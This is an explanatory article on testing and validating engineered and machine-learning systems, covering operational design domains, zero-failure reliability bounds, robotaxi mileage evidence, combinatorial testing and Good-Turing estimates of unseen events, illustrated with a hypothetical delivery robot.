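# The limits of testing, and telling users under which conditions a system has been validated

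## What it means to validate a system for stated conditions

Validating a system means showing that it does its job for the people who use it, in the places where they use it. Engineers validate cars, spacecraft, medical devices and AI models before release, largely by running them and checking the results, but they cannot test a system in every situation in which it will later be used. Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that any nontrivial program accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could try, and that an input that works may differ from one that fails by a single bit out of thousands. Testing can therefore show only that the system performed acceptably under certain conditions and give reason to expect the same under conditions close to them.

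Providers cannot explain the limits of their testing to users until they have worked out what that testing supports. The draft standard *Road Vehicles* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization, uses the phrase "informed safety" for the state in which a maker has defined what an automated vehicle can and cannot do and has explained this clearly to the end user.

Suppose a company builds a small delivery robot for city pavements. The engineers design it for rain, but the autumn is dry and they can test it only in light rain. The sales department advertises it for "all weather", and in January a customer sends it out in snow.

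Something similar has happened. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) described robots stuck in the city's snow and passers-by helping them out. One operator, Serve Robotics, said its robots would soon have snow tyres, and another, Coco, said its robots already had them. Popular Science mentions a video of a Coco robot submerged in flood water in Los Angeles.

### Testing, verification and validation

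Testing means running the system and checking what it does. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of its engineering handbook, adds that a test yields information "at discrete points" under controlled conditions. If the robot's engineers hose down a stretch of concrete and drive the robot over it forty times, they have forty observations of that robot on that wet concrete.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* requires proof for every sentence in the requirements that contains the word "shall". If the robot's specification includes the line "the robot shall stop within 50 centimetres on wet concrete", the forty runs can verify it. Testing is only one way to verify a system, and often a weak one. Other ways include code inspections and analysis of the program text. Testing alone is usually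 not enough to establish that software is fit for its intended use, according to FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US regulator's guidance on medical-device software.

Validation checks whether the system serves its actual use, with typical users, in the intended environment. A product can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, the robot may stop within 50 centimetres on wet concrete every time, but its customers may live on streets of cobbles and wet leaves. Checking the robot more carefully against its specification would not reveal this problem, because the fault is in the specification. NASA advises settling early on a detailed account of how people will operate the product, and continuing to talk to those people.

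The meaning of "validation" varies between fields. FDA observes that many software textbooks treat verification and validation as the same thing. ISO (2022), in its standard on the safety of automated driving functions, uses "validation" to mean assurance that a vehicle will meet set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. The word "validated" in a brochure therefore conveys fairly little unless the reader knows the use, conditions and standard it refers to. FDA also concedes that a developer "cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. The developer ends up with a level of confidence, which should be higher where a failure would do more harm.

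### Four sets of conditions

An operating condition is any feature of the surroundings, inputs, users or duration of use that can affect how a system behaves. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024), a talk from the German Aerospace Center, shows how to list the possible values of each feature and then form every combination. Three types of road and two times of day make six combinations. For the robot, four kinds of weather and two kinds of light make eight. The shares of trips in the last column are invented.

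| Condition | Designed for | Tested, with good results | Sold for | Share of January trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | yes | yes | yes | 45% |
| Dry, night | yes | yes | yes | 25% |
| Light rain, day | yes | yes | yes | 8% |
| Light rain, night | yes | no | yes | 6% |
| Heavy rain, day | yes | no | yes | 2% |
| Heavy rain, night | yes | no | yes | 2% |
| Snow, day | no | no | yes | 7% |
| Snow, night | no | no | yes | 5% |

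The conditions that a system is designed to work in are its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from automated driving, which has standards for how to write one down. According to a note in ISO's driving standard, "designed" in this definition means "specified", so listing heavy rain in an ODD doesn't establish that the system can cope with it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how this gap between what is specified and what the system can do arises in systems that learn from data. A car built for Europe that meets a Chinese traffic sign has left its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it if the training images contained too few examples.

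A system's validated envelope is the set of operating conditions for which there is evidence, from tests and other sources, that it performs acceptably. Developers of high-risk systems present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The envelope excludes tested conditions in which the system failed, but it may include untested ones if engineers have good grounds for inferring the result from similar conditions. For example, a robot that copes with one and with three millimetres of rain an hour will probably cope with two. Such inferences are less reliable for machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that safety there depends on assuming that the system responds smoothly between its training examples, and that some algorithms make this hard to achieve. Where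 the envelope ends is therefore partly a judgement.

The permitted conditions are those in which users may operate the system, as set by instructions, contracts, laws, software locks and advertisements. They should fall within the envelope. An advertised claim of "all weather" operation goes beyond even the ODD, and nothing prevents this, since engineers write the ODD and salespeople write the advertisement.

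The conditions **met in practice** can only be forecast before release. In automated driving, this forecast is called the target operational domain, and according to CCAM taxonomy's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), a European glossary, it may include conditions outside the ODD. Operation in conditions for which there is no adequate evidence is out-of-envelope use, whether or not the user knows it. In the table, such use makes up 22% of January trips, and the customer, who has read the advertisement, is unaware of it.

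The last column is an operational profile: how often each operating condition occurs in actual use. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, explains that he and his colleagues developed the idea to make tests as realistic as possible, so that measured reliability would reflect real use. It can matter a great deal. Say the robot fails on one trip in 1,000 without snow and on one trip in ten with it. The January failure rate is then

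0.88 × 0.001 + 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.013,

or 13 failures in every 1,000 trips. The company's own figure of one in 1,000 was honest, and in July it will be right again. In January it is wrong by a factor of 13, with no change at all to the robot.

### How a condition goes unanticipated

Heavy rain is the mildest case in the table. The engineers wrote it into the design but did not test for it.

Light rain at night is an easier gap to miss, because the robot passed separate tests at night and in light rain. Nobody tested the two together, and neither test could have exposed the problem of headlights glaring off wet pavement into the camera. Shakeri describes a similar case based on real rules. A United Nations regulation allows automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, and at that speed the car must detect what is ahead at 150 metres or more. Shakeri concludes that a car with only cameras must not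 drive at 130 km/h at night, which is a restriction on the combination of speed, darkness and sensor.

Conditions can also change after testing ends. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which a system was trained or tested and those it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues give some causes: a camera that starts to blur, a sensor mount that loosens and vibrates, and more rain than the designers had planned for. Moving a system to a new setting has the same effect. The National Academies give the example of a veterans' hospital that installs an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital's patients.

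The system itself can also change. FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the software was first produced and distributed had introduced the defect. The figures are old and cover only problems serious enough for a recall, but updates can still introduce defects. FDA requires developers to re-establish that software is valid after any change, however small. If the robot's software were updated in December, the results of its autumn tests might no longer apply.

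Adversaries pose a different problem because they choose the conditions. The National Academies report that researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers. An operational profile is of little use against such attacks, because a pattern that would appear by chance once in a million trips can appear on every trip once someone learns that it makes a delivery robot stop and hand over its order.

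Finally, the table has no row for conditions that nobody thought of. Shakeri warns against defining a domain by adding up the situations that vehicles have already met, since that would leave out the unknown ones. The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for settings such as streets and hospitals, where new kinds of object or disease will appear even while the system stays within its domain. According to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*, a Serve robot broke the glass of a bus shelter and a Coco robot then broke another, which one of the companies called a first in over a million miles of deliveries. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the engineers never thought of glass shelters or thought of them and didn't run the test. The difference matters to the company because it can schedule a test for any condition on its list, but needs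 some other defence against conditions that aren't on it.

### Failures inside and outside the envelope

Suppose the robot runs off a kerb. What the company should do about it depends on where this happened.

On a dry afternoon the robot was inside its validated envelope, the conditions in which evidence supported acceptable performance. Acceptable performance is seldom perfect, so one accident may be consistent with the failure rate the company had accepted. If accidents continue, either the robot has a defect or the tests were poor, and the company has to repair the robot, test again, or narrow the envelope. Under University of York guidance on autonomous systems, developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions may need to restrict them further. Glass bus shelters are common on Chicago pavements, so the accidents involving them called for repairing the robot.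 Serve's Ali Kashani says in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* that the company immediately began working to change how its robots behave near shelters.

If the same accident happens in snow, it does not discredit the tests, because none of them covered snow. Retuning the kerb detector may not help. The company can keep the robot indoors when it snows, make it recognise snow and stop, or do the design work and testing needed to add snow to the envelope. For vehicles, York asks for detection plus a safe state, which the vehicle reaches by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a minimum-risk condition.

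The engineers designed the system to work in heavy rain but have no evidence that it does, so the sensible course is to withdraw permission to use it in those conditions until they have run the tests.

A failure outside the validated conditions is not always user error. Under ISO's driving standard, a driver who switches on an automated system outside the ODD given in the manual commits "direct misuse", whether or not the car could have prevented it. But the robot's customer had no such manual. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines intended use as use in accordance with the information that comes with the product. The box was labelled "all weather", so driving through snow was intended use. Even a manual that excluded snow would not have settled the matter, because under the guide, suppliers should also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse",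 meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Customers in cold cities can be expected to order dinner in winter. Responsibility therefore depends heavily on which conditions the company permitted, while the engineering remedy depends on which conditions it had evidence for. An inquiry that confuses the two is likely to fix the wrong thing.

### Mitigation and residual risk

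A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The ISO/IEC guide calls it a risk reduction measure, where risk is the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The guide ranks safer design first, which for the robot means deeper treads and a top speed of walking pace. Guards and protective devices come second, such as a soft bumper and a sensor that halts the robot when it detects snow. Information for users comes last because they might not follow it, and the guide forbids suppliers to substitute it for the other two. But if a condition is still untested at release, a plain warning may be most of what the company can offer.

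Residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations are in place. The slow robot with the soft bumper will still sometimes slide into someone's ankles, and the snow sensor will miss some snow. ISO/IEC holds that every product carries some residual risk, and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It also advises against labelling products "safe", because the public tends to take the word as a promise of protection from all hazards. It prefers "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering", for example. By the same reasoning, "tested in rain of up to three millimetres an hour" is a better label for the robot's box than "safe in the rain".

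Any estimate of residual risk covers only the hazards that someone has identified. The risk from conditions nobody thought of also remains, but the company's risk assessment has no figure for it.

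## How much can be proved by testing without failures

If the delivery robot stopped in time on all forty of its runs on wet concrete, its failure rate there could still be well above zero. We can use elementary probability to calculate how far above.

### The 3/n bound

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails one time in ten would get through forty runs without a failure with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so after forty clean runs the engineers can fairly rule out a failure rate that high. A robot that fails one time in a hundred would get through them 67% of the time, so forty clean runs are hardly any evidence against that rate.

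To get a bound, find the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

For forty runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.5% (7.2% without the approximation). The engineers can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails on wet concrete less than about one time in thirteen. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test series would have no failures. It is not the probability that this robot is good enough, which would also depend on what the engineers had reason to believe before testing.

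If a system runs n times without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A bound of one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 runs without a failure, and one in a million takes three million. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that has answered n test prompts acceptably. One failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. With no failures, the bound at 99% confidence is about 4.6/n. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore requires 4,600 demands without a failure to claim that a safety system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 to claim at most once in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, so testing claims at this level is feasible.

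### One failure in a billion missions

Aircraft controls have to be far more reliable than that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the usual requirement for civil transport aircraft, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

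Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. They were engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their example is a system whose probability of failure must be 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. Software doesn't wear out, and a program that fails on some input will usually fail on it every time, but nobody can predict when the outside world will supply that input. Failures therefore arrive at random, and if they do so at a constant rate, the mean time to failure must be

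10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

which is about 1.1 million years. Testing several copies at once divides the wait. Ten copies bring it down to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, though Butler and Finelli note that such systems are too expensive for anyone to test more than about ten. Even the 114 years is only the expected wait for a single failure, which is weak evidence about a rate. By the 3/n bound, all 10,000 copies would have to run without failure for about 340 years to establish the claim at 95% confidence.

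Hardware designers get around a similar problem by duplicating parts. Software designers could have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer, but the versions may not fail independently, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Longer tests would not settle the matter for very reliable programs. If versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and designers who assume independence will overestimate the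 system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

### Learning from repaired bugs

Judging a program only by the final version's failure-free tests may seem wasteful, because it ignores the earlier failures and repairs. Reliability growth models use that history. Developers test the program until it fails, repair it and test again. The model then fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extends it to the current version.

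Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth, and the fitted curve divided it by about four with each repair. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second takes 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so the target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per mission is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted curve, the program reaches that target after 23 repairs. But developers can repair a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd bug would cause one about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, that is a wait of 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also rest on the generous assumption that a curve fitted to six repairs still holds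 for the next seventeen.

Testing takes a long time because frequent bugs show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system. After 40 failures, its testers had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

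The last repair may itself have introduced a new fault. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the repair. FDA's recall figures support this caution, since most of the software defects in them came from changes made after the product was first released.

### The exception for slow systems

Butler and Finelli do allow one case in which testing can establish extreme reliability. The expected test time is roughly

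R × K × t / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in actual use, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted probability of failure. If K is small, the system has few opportunities to fail during a mission, and a fast test rig can run through years of its working life in minutes. With a tenth of a second per test and the same target of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, they calculate:

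| Inputs in actual use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

But testers cannot choose which row applies to their system. A digital flight-control system needs ten or more inputs a second to keep the aircraft steady. Systems with fewer inputs tend to do more computing on each one, so a tenth of a second is optimistic for the lower rows, and a person or program also has to check every answer. Butler and Finelli conclude that the exception exists but rarely applies to the real-time systems they were concerned with.

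### What prior evidence adds

Engineers always know more about a system than the 3/n bound assumes, such as who built it, by what methods, and how earlier products turned out. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, together called the prior, and revises these probabilities using the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to find out how much such knowledge helps.

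An observer starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can give even odds on another 1,000. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure to give even odds on another billion.

Next they consider an observer with a definite prior. The requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the budget allows only 1,000 hours of testing. In one of their examples, the observer can meet this requirement after a test without failures only if the observer already believed there was a 45.8% chance of the system lasting a million hours. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all the final confidence comes from the prior.

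A good track record does less to justify such a strong prior than one might expect. If a development method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product will miss its target. Even this figure assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. Combining a good track record with a long test without failures is better than having either alone, but they do not expect a dramatic improvement.

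Engineers may still be able to build systems this reliable. Littlewood observes that the service records of recent civil aircraft had borne out the claims made before they flew, but that equally competent engineers got the Ariane 5 rocket wrong. He argues that testing before release cannot distinguish the two cases. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the software so heavily. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's designers could never assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so in practice they had to install separate backups.

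### Robotaxi mileage as evidence

Fatal road accidents are also rare, per mile driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, the 3/n bound gives

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

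without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the easiest version of the question, and Kalra and Paddock also answer harder ones:

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than for human drivers (no failures allowed) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
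| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires far more miles because measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula for runs without failures, and Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation only where they expect more than 30 events.

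When they wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. The project has since become Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page. Waymo (2026) reported on its blog that the total was about 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that all American operators together had driven about 300 million miles by December 2025. The estimate is rough because it scales up Waymo's mileage by its approximate share of the market.

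This is strong evidence about injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The evidence about deaths is weaker, because Waymo's headline figures count them together with serious injuries. The bound also requires 275 million miles without a death, and one death would raise that to about 435 million.

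Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test drives alone cannot prove self-driving cars safe before release still seems right. Waymo collected most of its miles after release, while carrying the public. It justifies releasing the cars with a safety case rather than the mileage, and uses the crash data to check the decision afterwards.

It is also unclear how many of the miles are evidence about Waymo's current cars. Bryan Reimer of MIT, quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), warns that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the current version may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Under Littlewood's rule for repaired programs, the count would restart with every update. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to reach 275 million. Restarting the count is surely too strict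 for a minor update, but nobody has a good method for deciding how much of the old mileage to keep.

An overall figure can also hide local differences. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin the robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

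In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Regulators had restricted the service over similar incidents in May, and the company's corrections had not worked. Waymo said the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, Sataua reports. The ban is consistent with the crash statistics, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways from the human figures, and closed freeway lanes presumably make up a tiny part of 271 million miles.

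### Ways to need fewer trials

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and would have to supplement road tests with other methods, including simulation and accelerated testing.

A developer can simulate 275 million miles at little cost and without putting anyone at risk, but the result is a bound on the failure rate in the simulator. That bound applies to the road only if the simulator reproduces everything that matters to the system, in realistic proportions. Littlewood says that engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long been able to simulate operation accurately. However, a reactor protection system reads a limited set of instruments, while the delivery robot encounters wet leaves, dogs and children. The simulator will not include wet leaves if the robot's engineers did not think of them.

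Accelerated testing can mean running tests faster than real time, as in Butler and Finelli's slow systems, or making them harsher than real use. Harsher tests work well for mechanical parts. If the robot's wheel motor survives a month at twice its normal load, it should last much longer at the normal one. This inference is valid only if there is an identifiable stress and less of it is always easier to bear. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, with no such stress behind them. A program may handle a large volume of data and then fail on one ordinary input, so they regard stress tests of software mainly as a way of finding bugs.

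Conservative Bayesian inference tackles the difficulty that hardly anyone can defend a complete prior. The assessor states only a part of it that the evidence supports, for example a confidence c that the program contains no faults at all. The remaining probability, 1 − c, could lie at any failure rate p, and the assessor places it wherever it does most damage to the final claim. After n clean tests, the chance of failure on the next demand is then at most the largest value, over all p, of

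(1 − c) × p × (1 − p)ⁿ / (c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ).

A high failure probability p adds little to the estimated risk because the clean tests make it very unlikely, and a very low p adds little because failures would be rare. The worst case is a p near 1/n, where n is the number of tests. With 90% initial confidence that the system is perfect and 1,000 clean tests, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1 in 25,000, whereas an observer with no prior opinion would put it at about 1 in 1,000. With 50% initial confidence, the limit is only about 1 in 3,600. The method is conservative about everything except the initial confidence, c, which still needs evidence. A formal proof might provide that evidence for a short shutdown program, but no one could seriously claim any confidence that a neural network for recognising pedestrians is perfect.

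Littlewood uses a similar argument for a complex safety system that has a simple backup. He makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. If tests show that the main system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and analysis gives 99% confidence that the backup is perfect, then the two together fail at most once in a million demands (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²). This would have been much harder to show directly. He also has to assume that faults in the backup's design are unrelated to failures of the main system, which is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently.

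Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic about testing itself, at least for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* begins with the problems caused by having no figure for a program's reliability. A system might fail if one part fails, with probability 10⁻⁵, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, where the backup's probability is 10⁻². Analysts who give the program an absurdly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹, will concentrate on the single part. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and backup both fail with probability 10⁻⁴ and should get attention first. An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid this mistake.

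Ashmore then shows that such estimates can be practical. Claiming a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, and his laboratory's equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. A machine with 32 cores would need less than eight minutes. A program that takes only three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could try them all within a day.

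Ashmore's claim depends on his assumptions that the requirements are correct, that the test hardware behaves like the real hardware, and that an automatic checker can recognise a wrong answer. In statistical tests, each input must also occur as often as it does in service. He accepts that the approach won't suit every program. Real-time software, for example, would need 4.61 million hours of testing instead of 4.61 million tests, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

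### Trials drawn from actual use

All these calculations, except the one for testing every possible input, assume that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. The forty runs on wet concrete are a poor sample even of wet concrete, because the engineers made them all on one hosed stretch. The robot saw almost the same thing each time, so it probably behaved in almost the same way. The forty runs may therefore provide little more evidence than a single run, although the formula counts them as forty.

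The failure rate p also depends on the operational profile, so a bound that the engineers get from 3,000 trips without a failure in a dry October does not hold for the robot in a snowy January. If test and use differ only in how often each condition occurs, the engineers can correct the bound by reweighting the results. They cannot do this for snow, because none of the October trips took place in snow.

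## Why some operating conditions are never tested

The robot's engineers could fill the gap in their October data by waiting for snow. Other gaps are harder to fill because conditions combine in too many ways to test them all, some events are too rare to turn up in tests, and the world changes after testing ends. Engineers also skip some tests because an assumption they have never checked makes those tests seem pointless.

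### Too many combinations

Suppose the engineers list 20 factors that might affect the robot, such as rain, light, slope and load, and give each of them five levels. That makes 5²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴. At one run a minute, testing them all would take about 180 million years. Even Ashmore's 32-core machine, which ran about 10,000 software tests a second, would need about 300 years.

Combinatorial testing needs far fewer tests. The testers include every pair of levels (or every triple) in at least one test, and don't try to cover all larger combinations. Each test sets all 20 factors, so it covers 190 pairs. Any two factors have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, and a test can cover only one of them, so covering all the pairs takes at least 25 tests, and covering all the triples takes at least 125. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and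 Gallo, 2004) estimates that the practical number is up to two or three times the minimum. At three times the minimum, about 75 tests should cover all the pairs, and about 375 all the triples.

A set of tests like this is called a covering array. Here is a small one for four yes-or-no factors, which have 16 combinations:

| Run | Night | Wet pavement | Slope | Full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
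| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, but none of the five runs has an empty robot on wet pavement by day. If an empty robot rides higher on its springs and low sun reflected off the wet pavement blinds its camera, the tests will miss the problem because it occurs only when all three conditions are present.

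How much this matters depends on how many factors it takes to trigger real faults. Kuhn and his co-authors studied 329 error reports from a large data system at NASA. A single factor triggered 67% of the failures, one or two triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kuhn and his co-authors also reviewed earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

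NIST reports that it has never seen a failure involving more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but warns that nothing guarantees finding every defect. For 20 factors with five levels each, covering every combination of six takes at least 15,625 tests. A computer can run that many on a small program in seconds, but testing a robot would require somebody to arrange the rain, the slope and the pedestrians for each run.

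The evidence is good for the kinds of software that NIST studied, but it comes from failures that somebody found and explained. Only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical study had enough detail to count the conditions. Faults that need seven conditions would be unusually hard to reproduce, so they are probably underrepresented. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for real-time software, where failures can depend on the order of events. Testers also have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into a few classes and assume that the system behaves the same way throughout each class.

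A covering array also covers only the levels that someone has listed. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the Ariane 5 rocket failed because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than that of Ariane 4. Testing every pair or triple of Ariane 4's conditions would not have revealed the problem.

For systems that learn from data, there is less reason to expect a few factors to explain most failures. *TestifAI* (2026) describes this expectation as an assumption of combinatorial testing. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how well the assumption held for four small open models that answer questions about pictures. They damaged the picture (with blur, for example), the wording of the question (with typing errors), or both. They used five kinds of damage for the picture and five for the question, each at four strengths, which gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations.

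Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, answered 540 and 658 of the 1,500 questions correctly in their original form and under each of the 40 single changes. But they got 29% and 26% of those questions wrong under at least one combination of changes. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred or when a few letters in the question were wrong, but answered "brown" with both changes.

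Covering every pair of settings took 25 tests per question, and on average these tests found only 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions. The tests varied four factors, the kind and strength of each type of damage, and many failures occurred only at particular settings of all four. Starting with the most severe combinations found more of the vulnerable questions (65% and 68%), and an order based on the failures of other models found the most, about 80%. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined trials failed, so an average score would have hidden the problem. The results may differ for larger models.

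Covering more combinations is still worthwhile. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. But a covering array cannot provide a failure rate, because its tests do not reflect how often each condition occurs in use, an objection Wiesbrock (2026) raises in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. The 3/n bound therefore does not apply to these tests.

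### Rare kinds of event

A covering array can include only factors that someone has thought of. The company has to discover the others by running the robot, and it would like to know how many are left to find.

Say it keeps a log of every occasion on which something odd makes the robot stop for help, and staff sort the entries by kind. After 500 entries they have 60 kinds. Dogs on long leads appear 45 times and dropped scarves 12 times, while 25 kinds appear exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use these figures in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

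chance that the next entry is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations = 25 / 500 = 5%.

This works because the next entry, number 501, relates to the first 500 in nearly the same way that an entry picked at random from the log relates to the other 499. The picked entry's kind is missing from the other 499 only if it is one of the 25 kinds that appear once, which has a probability of 25/500.

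The estimate is useful because it doesn't require a list of the missing kinds. It assumes that the next entry comes from the same mixture of places and seasons as the earlier ones, so the 5% would not hold in the first week of snow. It also depends on how finely the staff sort the entries, and it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of event could do. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too low for a short log.

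The log is also limited to events the robot detected. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends counting anomalies and near misses, since they can reveal new ways of failing before anyone is hurt. But some near misses go unrecorded. In one of his examples, a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car logs no problem because it kept the required two metres from the pedestrian.

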